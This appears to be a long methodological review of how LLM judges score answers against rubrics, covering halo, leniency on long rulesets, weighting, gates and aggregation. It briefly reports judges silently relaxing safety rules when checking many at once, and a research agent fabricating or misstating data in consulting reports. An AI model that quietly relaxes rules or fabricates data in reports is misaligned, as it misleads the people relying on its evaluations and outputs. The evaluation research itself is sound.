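The audit could not determine whether LLM judges show more halo than people do. Its registered comparison suggested that they might, since the judges' average exceeded the human average by 0.116, just above the required margin of 0.10. But the judges had marked Portuguese essays and the people English ones. When the judges scored two sets of the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, the result reversed. On one set, the judges' halo ranged from 0.07 to 0.36, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other,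 it ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

That doesn't rule out a problem with the judges either. The same human raters had a halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model was fitted to them alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when it was fitted to people and judges together. The estimate depends too much on the calculation to support a firm ranking of people and machines, and the paper leaves the question open for a new registered study.

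### One rule alone, or 57 at once

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that a long rubric makes a judge more lenient. This effect differs from halo, in which scores move together. In one of their cases, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. An AI assistant says that it generally is, suggests a dose and adds that it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 finds a violation when it checks only the rule against giving regulated advice, but finds none when it checks 57 rules including that one.

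The rules are a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. Six judges assessed 500 exchanges between users and AI systems: Olmo 3 32B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Muse Glimmer 30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each judge answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the response broke the rules, five times per question. With "no" as 0, "unsure" as ½ and "yes" as 1, a judge is consistent if

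verdict on the whole ruleset = the highest of its verdicts on the individual rules

An exchange that breaks any one rule also breaks the set. Liao and colleagues use the term multi-rule inconsistency for cases where a judge's verdict on the set doesn't match its verdicts on the individual rules. This happened in roughly 10 to 30 percent of exchanges with two rules and 40 to 80 percent with all 57, depending on the judge. The judges were almost always more lenient when they judged the rules together.

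Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as "Be concise and conversational", where leniency does little harm. But the judges were also more lenient on rules that the Model Spec puts in its top tier, including the one on preventing imminent real-world harm. When the prompt stated the tiers and the measure counted missed violations only for top-tier rules, every judge was still inconsistent in at least 20 percent of exchanges.

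Random variation does not explain why the two ways of checking disagree more as the ruleset grows, since disagreement between repeated draws stayed low and roughly constant. But some of the growth occurs simply because more rules give more chances to disagree. If the two ways of checking disagree on 2 percent of verdicts, independently for each rule, at least one rule will be in dispute in 4 percent of exchanges with two rules and in 68 percent with 57. The rising curve therefore doesn't prove that the verdict on each rule becomes more likely to change as the list gets longer.

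Yu and colleagues have more direct but mixed evidence on that point. On ResearchQA, the average gap between Qwen3 32B's separate and joint scores grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. On HealthBench's pass/fail criteria, the same model's agreement fell only slightly, from 89.5 to 88.4 percent.

The stricter verdict may not be the right one. Lawyers read a statute as a whole, and "Be concise" plausibly requires less next to "Be thorough but efficient". A judge that checks 57 rules in isolation may flag many responses that a sensible reader would accept. Liao and colleagues accept that context can matter, but they object that the judge makes these adjustments silently, so a rule meant as absolute can become negotiable without its writers knowing.

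The first of three remedies was structured prompting. When asked only for an overall verdict, some judges skipped rules. Gemma mainly checked the ones it judged suspicious, and Olmo sometimes focused on one rule and left out the rest. The structured prompt required judges to record a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one. Inconsistency fell for Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna but rose for Muse Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5. Substantial inconsistency remained even with this prompt, so skipped rules can't fully explain it.

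Further training worked better. When Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma for whole-ruleset verdicts that matched its own earlier rule-by-rule verdicts, its inconsistency on new exchanges fell from 71 to 38 percent. The training changed 36 percent of its whole-ruleset verdicts but under 4 percent of its verdicts on individual rules. They point out that one could equally train the individual verdicts to agree with the lenient overall one. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of verdict the judge should be trained to match.

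The last remedy was an automated process that rewrote the ruleset to remove ambiguities while searching for cases that remained ambiguous. With the two best versions, 18 and 21 percent of the test exchanges became consistent, while 4 percent became inconsistent. Both versions added explicit priorities and exemptions. However, just stating the Model Spec's own priority tiers in the prompt helped three judges, made two worse and had no clear effect on the other.

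### Are separate scores more accurate?

Separate calls keep criteria from influencing each other, but the scores can still be wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test against human opinion. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, with human preferences on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the pairs on all five criteria in one call and then on each criterion in a separate call.

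When the judges gave only verdicts, separate calls lowered macro-F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 100 that counts A, B and tie verdicts equally, by only 0.2 points on average. When the judges also had to explain each verdict first, separate calls lowered it by 3.0 points, and all twelve judges did worse. Their explanations were about twice as long as in the joint calls. Writing at length about a single quality may lead a judge to report differences that people don't see. People called 72 percent of the truthfulness comparisons a tie, and judges generally choose ties too rarely. Mikhailov and colleagues used one annotator's label per comparison (checked by a reviewer) and ran each judge once, so small differences mean little, but a drop in all twelve judges is stronger evidence of a real effect.

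Yu and colleagues compared their judges with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench instead. The table shows how often each judge's verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1's.

| Judge | Criteria scored separately | Criteria scored together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |

The two smallest models did better when they judged the criteria together, and the two larger ones did slightly better when they judged them separately. GPT-4.1 is itself an LLM judge, so it is a weak standard of truth. Still, these results give no reason to assume that the separate score is the correct one.

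*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared both formats on a larger scale, using 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from seven human-labeled benchmarks. Three inexpensive judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) scored one criterion at a time and, eight days later, whole rubrics. The study then repeated the whole-rubric requests for 106 answers to measure how much scores vary between identical runs. Only changes beyond that variation count as an effect of the format.

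The study's main conclusions were the same in both formats. The LLM judges were seldom significantly more accurate than much cheaper classifier-like models, and on graded scales the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. These results are averages, which can stay the same even when individual verdicts change in opposite directions, but they suggest that interference is not the main reason judges differ from people. Judges make many errors even when they see a single criterion, and separate calls can't remove those.

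### What separate calls cost

Checking 57 rules separately on 500 exchanges, five times each, takes 142,500 calls per judge, compared with 2,500 for checking all the rules together. The cost grows more slowly than the number of calls, according to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, but the difference can still matter when a judge supplies rewards during training.

A judge that sees only one criterion also loses context. Another criterion may clarify an ambiguous one or help the judge notice a flaw relevant to both. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all influence between criteria as harmful and can't distinguish useful context from interference. Liao and colleagues kept some of the context by including any other rule that the tested rule referred to. This is a reasonable compromise for rubrics whose criteria depend on each other.

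Separate calls also make the errors in criterion scores more independent, which makes the overall rating less noisy but the gaps between criterion scores noisier. In the four-criterion example, with its stated weights and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each score, suppose the correlation between errors falls from 0.31 to 0.16, as the median halo did in the essay audit. The standard deviation of the overall rating then falls from 0.37 to 0.34, while that of the gap between any two criterion scores rises from 0.59 to 0.65, because less of the error is shared and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. These figures only give an idea of the scale, since the audit measured correlations across essays, not across runs.

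When a rule fails an answer for any single violation, independent errors are much worse than errors that occur together. If each of 57 checks has an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm, 68 percent of flawless answers will fail. If the false alarms all fell on the same answers, only 2 percent would fail. A developer who moves a strict checklist from one call to many can therefore expect more failures, even if no individual check becomes less accurate.

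### Shifts in the scores reach the overall rating

Liao and colleagues also checked how well their judges combined verdicts. When a judge recorded a verdict on every rule and then one on the whole set, the overall verdict almost always followed from the recorded ones, so the inconsistency came from the verdicts on the rules. Computing the overall verdict in code would therefore have changed almost nothing, because the code would have received the same lenient verdicts.

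Summed scores also change when criteria are judged together. Yu and colleagues totaled each answer's scores on ResearchQA under separate and joint scoring. The two totals matched for only 21 to 31 percent of answers, depending on the model, and differed by 1.6 to 2.3 points on average, within a possible range of about 30. The correlation between them was at least 0.90, so a ranking of answers would mostly stay the same, but whether an answer meets a fixed pass mark is more likely to change.

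Rubrics written for each query can also differ in their number of criteria. HealthBench has between 2 and 32 criteria per conversation, so a criterion about clarity may appear with one other criterion in one conversation and thirty in the next. If the other criteria affect its score, equally clear responses can get different clarity scores on different queries, even when code applies the same aggregation rule without error.

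A weighted rating can also change when the plain average doesn't. The business-ethics answer scored 3, 3 and 4 when the criteria were judged separately and 4, 2 and 4 when they were judged together, and both sets add up to 10. With a weight of 0.6 on factual support, the second criterion, and 0.2 on each of the others, the rating drops from 3.2 to 2.8. If the rule instead requires at least 3 for factual support, the answer passes when the criteria are judged separately and fails when they are judged together, even though the code is correct both times.

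## What goes wrong when criterion scores are averaged?

An average can rank two answers in the wrong order even when the judge scores every criterion correctly. In the running example, answer A beats answer B by 3.75 to 3.5 on a plain average. But under the stated weights (0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for completeness and 0.1 each for clarity and tone), B wins by 3.8 to 2.9.

B leads by two points on correctness and one on completeness, while A leads by two points each on clarity and tone. A plain average counts every point equally, so A's four points beat B's three. With the stated weights, one point of correctness is worth five points of tone. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible lead is four points, so no lead on tone alone can make up for one point of correctness.

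Rough weights are enough to rank this pair correctly. The two answers tie when the weights move 22 percent of the way from equal to the stated ones, to about 0.30 for correctness, 0.26 for completeness and 0.22 each for clarity and tone. Beyond that point, B wins. A developer who knows only that correctness matters much more than tone would probably get the ranking right, as long as the scoring rule reflects that.

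*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes equal weighting of criteria as the common practice. In one of its examples, an answer that gives the wrong capital of France outscores one that says Paris because the wrong answer also has a heading and a friendly closing.

### Good tone can offset a wrong answer

Weights reduce this problem but don't remove it, because in any average a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. This is usually called compensation. Suppose answer C gets the facts wrong but is very well written and covers every point, so it scores 1, 5, 5 and 5. Its plain average is 4.0, ahead of both A and B. With the stated weights it still gets 3.0, just above A's 2.9, although A is more accurate.

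Weighting correctness more heavily is a clumsy fix. To bring C below 2, correctness would need a weight above 0.75, which leaves less than a quarter of the rating for the other criteria. A more direct fix is a gate that caps the rating at 2 whenever correctness is below 3. With this gate, A and C both get 2 and B keeps its 3.8.

However, the gate hides the difference between A and C, and it magnifies noise near the cutoff. For example, an answer with scores of 3, 4, 3 and 3 gets 3.3. If the judge lowers the correctness score from 3 to 2 on the next run, the weighted average drops by 0.5 to 2.8, but the gated rating drops by 1.3 to 2. Gates therefore work best on criteria that the judge scores reliably.

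In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the Polish qualifying exam for the National Board of Appeal, which rules on disputes over public tenders. A jury scored the substance and style of their written judgments, and some totals came close to the 50-point threshold even though every submission contained fundamental errors that would have disqualified it. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, an LLM judge using the examiners' criteria and model solution gave almost full marks to judgments that the examiners had failed.

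The jury's totals show compensation, since the jury saw the errors but the points still added up to a respectable score. The LLM judge's near-full marks look like a different problem, because the judge must have missed the errors or deducted very little for them. A gate can't fix that, since it acts only when the judge marks the criterion as failed.

### Nominal weights and effective weights

A criterion's influence on a ranking depends on both its nominal weight and how widely its scores vary. If a judge gives every answer a 4 for tone, tone can't affect the ranking, even with a weight of 0.5. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares two applicants to graduate school, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. Adding the numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7. Although the two measures have equal nominal weights,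 grades barely affect the ranking because they vary much less than test scores.

Dawes calls this kind of addition "nonsensical" unless one first standardises the variables by subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardising can matter even when criteria share one scale, as they usually do in a rubric, because a judge may use the whole scale for correctness and only 4 and 5 for tone.

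Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study a version of this problem in which a judge separates good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. They ask the judge whether an answer meets a criterion and compare its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". The score is the logarithm of their ratio, so a large positive score is a confident yes. They then write the score on criterion *k* as

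Dₖ = aₖ + ΔₖYₖ + εₖ

Yₖ is 1 if the answer really meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline aₖ is the average score of answers that don't meet it, and Δₖ, the reward gain, is how much higher the average is for answers that do. The residual εₖ is the rest of an individual answer's score, and it averages zero both among answers that meet the criterion and among those that don't. These definitions make the equation true for any set of scores, so it requires no assumptions about the judge.

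On average, meeting criterion *k* raises a weighted rating by wₖΔₖ, not by the criterion's weight wₖ. Here Δₖ is the difference in average score between answers that meet the criterion and answers that don't. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. Correct answers average 0.7 for correctness and incorrect ones 0.3, while complete answers average 0.95 for completeness and incomplete ones 0.05. Then Δₖ is 0.4 for correctness and 0.9 for completeness.

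| Criterion | Nominal weight | Gain | Weight × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

On these two criteria, a typical answer that is correct but incomplete scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.365. One that is complete but incorrect scores higher, at 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.435. The developer gave correctness more weight, but completeness affects the total more because the judge's scores for it are closer to 0 or 1.

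Fan and colleagues measured the gains on PointRubric, a dataset that records whether each answer really meets each criterion. The gains averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.35, when the small model Mistral 7B was the judge and scores were converted to probabilities. Some of the spread is probably noise, since each gain comes from the few candidate answers to one prompt.

The dataset's official weights count hard criteria three times as much as soft ones. Across ten combinations of judge and aggregation method, these weights gave a less accurate ranking than equal weights in four cases and made no difference in two, even though the correct ranking used the same three-to-one weights. All the differences were under two percentage points.

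### Why equalising the gains backfires

Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the raw scores made the rankings worse in all four tests. They rescaled each criterion so that answers that don't meet it averaged 0 and answers that do averaged 1. They gave this obvious remedy its best chance of working by using the true labels, which an evaluator normally wouldn't have. They measured the share of prompts for which the ratings put every pair of candidates in the right order, with a candidate that meets more criteria ranked above one that meets fewer. Candidates that meet equally many can go in either order.

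| Judge | Dataset | Raw scores | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | PointRubric | 75.30% | 70.26% |
| Mistral 7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 12.39% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | PointRubric | 84.89% | 79.14% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 21.95% |

Dividing by a small gain also enlarges the residual. In the example above, if the residuals on both criteria have a standard deviation of 0.1, rescaling raises it to 0.25 for correctness (0.1 / 0.4) and 0.11 for completeness (0.1 / 0.9). Correctness, which is harder for the judge to assess, now adds more noise to the rating than completeness does. Before rescaling, its low gain reduced its influence, which is wrong for an important criterion but sensible for an unreliable score.

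Unequal gains also don't always make rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues divide the gap between two candidates' ratings into three parts. The first depends only on how many more criteria the better candidate meets. The second, the gain term, is positive when the better candidate meets the high-gain criteria and negative when the worse one does. The third contains the residuals. On PointRubric, Mistral correctly ranked 99.0 percent of pairs when the gain term was positive and 86.4 percent when it was negative. For Qwen, the figures were 98.1 and 94.3 percent.

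Their own method leaves the gains unequal and limits how much any one score can contribute. For each prompt, it pools all candidates' scores on all criteria and sorts them. It then splits them into a low and a high cluster so that scores are as close as possible to their cluster's median. Scores below the lower median are raised to it, scores above the higher median are lowered to it, and code then averages the scores as usual.

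Averaging criterion scores can reverse a ranking. In a made-up example, one answer meets the first three of four criteria and the other meets only the fourth. The medians of the two clusters are −3.5 and 3.5.

| Answer | Scores on the four criteria | Plain average | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets three criteria | 2, 3, 4, −9 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Meets one criterion | −2, −3, −4, 14 | 1.25 | −1.25 |

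The plain average ranks the worse answer first because the judge was extremely confident about one criterion. Clipping limits the score on that criterion to 3.5, and the better answer then ranks first.

Clipping improved on the raw scores in all four tests, but mostly by a small amount. The largest gain was from 37.0 to 42.1 percent, for Qwen on RubricHub-6, and the other three were between 0.5 and 1.9 points. Switching the judge from Mistral to Qwen while keeping the raw scores helped much more than clipping, adding 9.6 points on PointRubric and 22.1 on RubricHub-6.

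The results also don't show whether the ratings match what people care about, because a model reviewed the labels for RubricHub-6 and the "correct" order in these tests counts all criteria equally. The floor and ceiling come from the answers to one prompt, so clipped ratings can rank those answers but aren't comparable with ratings on another prompt.

### The number of criteria acts as a hidden weight

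When every query has its own rubric, the weight given to facts or style can change from query to query without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose all criteria count equally, and one rubric has four criteria about facts and four about style, while another has twelve about facts and four about style. Style then makes up half of the first rating and a quarter of the second. An answer that meets half the factual criteria and all the style criteria gets 6 out of 8, or 75 percent, on the first query, but 10 out of 16, or 62.5 percent, on the second.

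Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, used DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks with 16 to 77 criteria each. Of its 3,934 criteria, 52 percent concern factual accuracy, 22 percent breadth and depth, 14 percent presentation and 12 percent citations. If all criteria counted equally, factual accuracy would make up about half of the total. That might be the right share, but it would result from how finely the rubric writers divided up the facts. DRACO does weight its criteria explicitly, but Wu and colleagues note that the points each theme contributes still depend on both the weights and the number of criteria.

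One solution is to fix the share of each theme in advance. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for financial spreadsheets built by AI agents, has 129 criteria, 36 of which apply only to some tasks. Each category keeps a fixed share of the final score because, when a criterion doesn't apply, its weight goes to the others in the same category. In the facts-and-style example, giving each theme half the rating would produce 75 percent on both queries.

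The number of points lost for failing one criterion can still change with how many others apply. If a category is worth 20 percent of the score and has four equal criteria, failing one lowers the score by 5 points, but if one of the four doesn't apply, failing another lowers it by 6.7. *MBABench-2.0* at least weights criteria differently on purpose. When all criteria apply, their weights range from 0.08 percent for using the right file extension to 10.36 percent for the accuracy of the final calculation.

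Overlapping criteria also add hidden weight to whatever they share. In a second example from Yang and colleagues, about longer hours, an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks loses to a less informative one whose recommendation satisfies three criteria that check nearly the same thing. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests removing one criterion and checking whether anything changes apart from the allocation of points. If not, the criterion is redundant.

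The guide doesn't treat a criterion as redundant just because it is a prerequisite for another. A rubric can reasonably include both "the code compiles" and "the code passes its tests" because they measure different things. In a plain average, though, code that doesn't compile loses the points for both, so a rubric writer should check that this is intended.

### What one failure costs

To put rubrics of different lengths on one scale, evaluators usually divide the weighted sum of criterion scores by the total weight. With equal weights, failing one criterion lowers the score by 6.3 points out of 100 on a rubric with 16 criteria and by 1.3 points on a rubric with 77. The same missing citation can therefore lower the score almost five times as much on one query as on another.

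Penalties make the differences larger. Wu and colleagues divide by the highest total possible on the positive criteria and subtract penalties from the numerator only. In their example, two positive criteria have weights of 10 and 5, and the judge scores them 4 and 2 out of 4, which gives 50 of a possible 60 units. A fault with a weight of −10 and a score of 3 subtracts 30, so the rating is 100 × (50 − 30) / 60 = 33.3. Without the fault, it would have been 83.3. If the positive weights had added up to 150 instead of 15, the same fault would have lowered the rating by 5 points instead of 50.

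Dividing within each query does have a use. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) do it in *CalibratedRubric* before averaging over queries, so that queries with many criteria don't dominate a system's score. If they pooled all the criteria instead, a task with 77 would count almost five times as much as a task with 16. *LifeSearch* also gives every task the same weight, however long its rubric. But when rubrics differ in length, a benchmark can't weight both queries and criteria equally. Weighting queries equally seems better for comparing systems, as long as nobody treats the points lost for one failure as a measure of its seriousness.

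*CalibratedRubric* also uses a classifier to sort queries into four types, each with its own aggregation rule. For decision support, criteria about whether the advice is actionable count five times as much as others, and for creative tasks, criteria about creativity count three times as much. High-risk tasks have deductions of 0.3 or 0.5 for violations, and questions about evidence use plain pass/fail scoring. Suppose an answer meets four criteria but fails a fifth about actionability. It gets 4 out of 5, or 80 percent, if the query is classified as a question about evidence, but 4 out of 9, or 44 percent, if it is classified as decision support. A classification error can therefore change a rating substantially even if every verdict is correct.

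When Chen, Sun and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 30 percent of the tasks, the gap between the top and bottom systems shrank from 94.9 to 84.0 points. With 10 percent mislabeled, it didn't change. They take the smaller gap as evidence that the task types matter. It shows that the labels affect scores, but a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean the ranking is more accurate. On their financial research benchmark, the task-specific rules and plain pass/fail scoring each had a correlation of 0.88 with a human reference ranking.

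### When weights hardly matter

Averaging may still be reasonable, because psychologists found decades ago that equal weights often work about as well as the best possible ones. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, considered predicting an outcome, such as success at university, from several measures. If the measures are standardised and a higher value on each predicts a better outcome, replacing the ideal weights with equal ones usually loses little accuracy, and even less when the measures are positively correlated.

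Equal weights work because the accuracy lost depends on the square of the error in a weight, so small errors matter very little. In Wainer's example with one standardised measure, the best weight is 0.9, and using 0.8 or 1.0 loses only 0.1², or 1 percent of the variation in the outcome. Equal weights also don't depend on a sample, whereas weights fitted to data partly fit the accidents of that sample and do worse on new cases.

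Dawes collected studies that compared people's predictions with several kinds of weighted sum. The table gives correlations with the actual outcome. The random weights always had the right sign, and only their size was random.

| Outcome to predict | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
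| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time and beat the fitted weights in two of the three cases. This is because accuracy barely changes as the weights move away from their best values, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". Even when two standardised measures X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

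The same reasoning applies to the four-criterion rubric. Suppose the criterion scores all have the same spread and every pair of criteria has the same correlation *r*. With *k* criteria and weights that add up to 1, the correlation between the plain average and the weighted one is

√[(r + (1 − r)/k) / (r + (1 − r)Σwᵢ²)]

With the stated weights, Σwᵢ² is 0.36. If the scores are also bell-shaped, the correlation determines how often the two averages put a random pair of answers in opposite orders.

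| Correlation between criteria | Correlation between the two averages | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.66 | 27% |
| 0 | 0.83 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 0.97 | 8% |

A correlation of 0.6 between criteria is realistic. In Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, former consultants scored 210 reports by three AI research agents on five criteria, which had an average correlation of about 0.60. Each report's score combined the average of these criteria with the share of factual checks it passed. Four alternative sets of weights changed no agent's score by more than 1.5 points, and the order of the agents stayed the same. This was a fairly gentle test, because three of the four sets only shifted weight between the factual checks and the criteria average, which had a correlation of 0.80. Still, the result suggests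 that exact weights don't matter much when the goal is only to rank a few systems over many tasks.

### When the classical result fails

The result doesn't hold when criteria conflict. Both Wainer and Dawes limit it to measures that aren't negatively correlated, and the first row of the table above shows why. Thoroughness and brevity, for example, often conflict. Even when criteria are positively correlated overall, they can conflict on a particular pair of answers, as they do on A and B.

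Dawes describes a case that makes the limit clearer. Denver's officials couldn't agree on how to weigh the stopping power of police bullets against the risk of injury, so two researchers weighted the considerations equally and found a bullet that everyone accepted. Dawes adds in a footnote that only eight bullets were worth considering, because every other bullet had an alternative that was at least as good on both counts and better on one. Any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight. Weights matter only for choosing among options that each have some advantage over the others. When a developer has already thrown out the plainly worse answers, the remaining ones are more likely to involve such trade-offs.

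Positive correlations between criterion scores can also be misleading. If a halo effect pulls the scores together, changing the weights will barely change the ratings, because the scores contain little separate information about each criterion. A developer who sees that reweighting makes little difference should check for a halo effect before concluding that the weights are fine.

Wainer and Dawes also had a different purpose. They wanted to predict an observable outcome, so the best weights were a matter of fact. In a rubric, the weights are often part of the definition of a good answer. An 8 percent rate of reversed pairs may be tolerable in a forecast, but it is harder to accept when the reversals favor polished answers over correct ones.

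Asthana and colleagues also calculated scores with a gate, a rule that sets a report's total to zero if it scores zero on any criterion. The theory doesn't cover gates, because they aren't weighted sums.

| Agent | Without the gate | With the gate | Reports with a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 61.5 | 61.4 | 7 of 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 52.6 | 21 of 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 29 of 70 |

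The gate lowered Claude's score by almost 12 points, many times more than any change of weights did. It barely lowered o3's score, because o3's seven failed reports scored zero on all five criteria and so already had very low totals. Claude's zeros were more scattered, and its most common failure was fabricated or seriously misstated data in reports that could still earn points on other criteria. The agents' order stayed the same, but the gap between Gemini and Claude doubled from 7 to 14 points.

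Absolute thresholds are the remaining exception. Dawes defends the use of correlations by arguing that most decisions are comparative, such as picking the best applicants for a fixed number of places. But when an evaluator accepts or rejects each answer separately, two rules can rank answers almost identically and still put the same answer on different sides of the pass mark. With a pass mark of 3.5, answer A passes on its plain average of 3.75 but fails on its weighted rating of 2.9.

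In the consulting study, a report was acceptable if it passed at least 80 percent of its factual checks, averaged at least 2.5 out of 3 on the criteria and had no zeros. Only 29 of the 210 reports qualified. Another 12 passed enough checks but scored below 2 on exactly one criterion, and Asthana and colleagues attribute their rejection to that criterion alone. The low-scoring criterion was the precision of calculations and other operations in five cases, the integrity of the data in four and the format in three.

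## What happens when the judge settles the trade-offs itself?

Code that averages the criterion scores applies the same formula every time. A judge that produces the overall rating itself can ignore a rule in the rubric, or make one up if the rubric doesn't give any. A judge that followed the rubric more reliably would fix the first problem but not the second, because it would still have no rule to follow.

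### Do the verdicts follow from the criterion scores?

One way to look for ignored rules is to compare a judge's verdicts with its own criterion scores. Feuer and colleagues did this on the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark, using schematic adherence. Four judges each compared other models' answers with a baseline model's. In a single reply, the judge rated the two answers against each other on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how to weight these criteria, and gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

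The table gives each judge's unexplained share, the part of the variation in its verdicts that a formula fitted to its criterion scores does not explain. Adding squares and products of the scores to a plain weighted sum explained only two to four percentage points more of the variation.

| Judge | Reasoning | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 44.6% |
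| QwQ-32B | Yes | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B | No | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Yes | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | No | 87.4–90.5% |

All four judges are old models, so these figures are a poor guide to current ones. The extreme halo effect mentioned earlier comes from the same study, where the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93 when averaged over the judges.

The mismatch disappeared when Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into one Elo-style rating per model, the kind that leaderboards publish. The criteria then explained 99.8 percent of the variance in the overall ratings. The researchers argue that the conversion hides the uncertainty in individual verdicts. Averaging over hundreds of prompts would hide any unsystematic error. The comparison also seems to have included only about a dozen models, and a formula with six adjustable numbers (five weights and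 a constant) will fit a dozen points well almost regardless of what the judge did.

### The prompt told the judge to change the weights

The rubric in this study contained no weights, but it included instructions for the judge to choose them for each task, with questions such as "is factuality more important here than style, or vice versa?" A judge that follows these instructions will weight correctness heavily on a tax question and style heavily on a poem. The fitted formula uses one set of weights for all the prompts, so these sensible changes count as unexplained variation in the ratings.

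The effect can be large. Suppose a judge follows its instructions perfectly and scores only correctness and style, and the two scores are uncorrelated and have the same spread. It uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on half the prompts, and 0.2 and 0.8 on the other half. The best-fitting formula weights both scores at 0.5. The verdicts have a variance of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the formula's errors have a variance of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The unexplained share is 0.18/0.68, or 26 percent, which is almost exactly GPT-4o mini's figure.

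However, changing the weights has much effect only if the criterion scores differ from each other. When the two scores have a correlation of 0.93, the same changes of weight leave just 1 percent unexplained, because it hardly matters which of two nearly identical scores gets the larger weight. If the correlations that Feuer and colleagues report hold for individual comparisons, changing weights can't explain much of GPT-4o mini's 26 percent. If they hold only for the models' average scores, changing weights could still explain it.

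Either way, changing weights can't account for all the unexplained variance in the verdicts of DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Even if a judge based each verdict on one criterion chosen at random and ignored the other four, the formula would explain 20 percent of the variance, provided the five criteria had the same spread and were uncorrelated. Any positive correlation would raise that share. Feuer and colleagues also failed to extract 13 to 17 percent of DeepSeek's criterion scores and recorded them as ties, but at that rate the failures would add only modestly to the unexplained share. DeepSeek's stated reasons therefore seem to have had little to do with its verdicts.

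The figures for the other judges could mean either that a judge adapts its weights to the prompt or that it disregards its own scores. Fitting separate weights to each group of similar prompts would help to distinguish the two. Feuer and colleagues define a measure that does this, but their published shares come from a single formula for all the prompts.

### When the rubric doesn't determine a winner

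Since even perfect schematic adherence can't reveal whether the judge's rule came from the rubric, Pan and colleagues start from the rubric and ask whether it determines a winner at all. In their example, a user asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking, which is free, or taking the bus, which is faster for longer trips. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four pass/fail criteria and allows a range of weights, from weighting 1 to weighting 2:

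| Criterion | A | B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total for A and B** | | | **0.70 and 0.30** | **0.30 and 0.70** |

A wins by 0.40 under the first weighting and loses by 0.40 under the second. Both weightings are consistent with the rubric, so a judge that picks a winner has made a trade-off that the rubric doesn't specify, even if every criterion score is correct.

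To generalise this, let xₖ be A's score on criterion *k* minus B's, and let *W* be the set of weightings that the rubric allows. For any one weighting, A's lead is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ. Over all the weightings in *W*, the lead ranges from some lowest value *L* to some highest value *U*. Pan and colleagues' rule is:

- A wins if *L* is above 0.
- B wins if *U* is below 0.
- Otherwise the rubric supports no winner.

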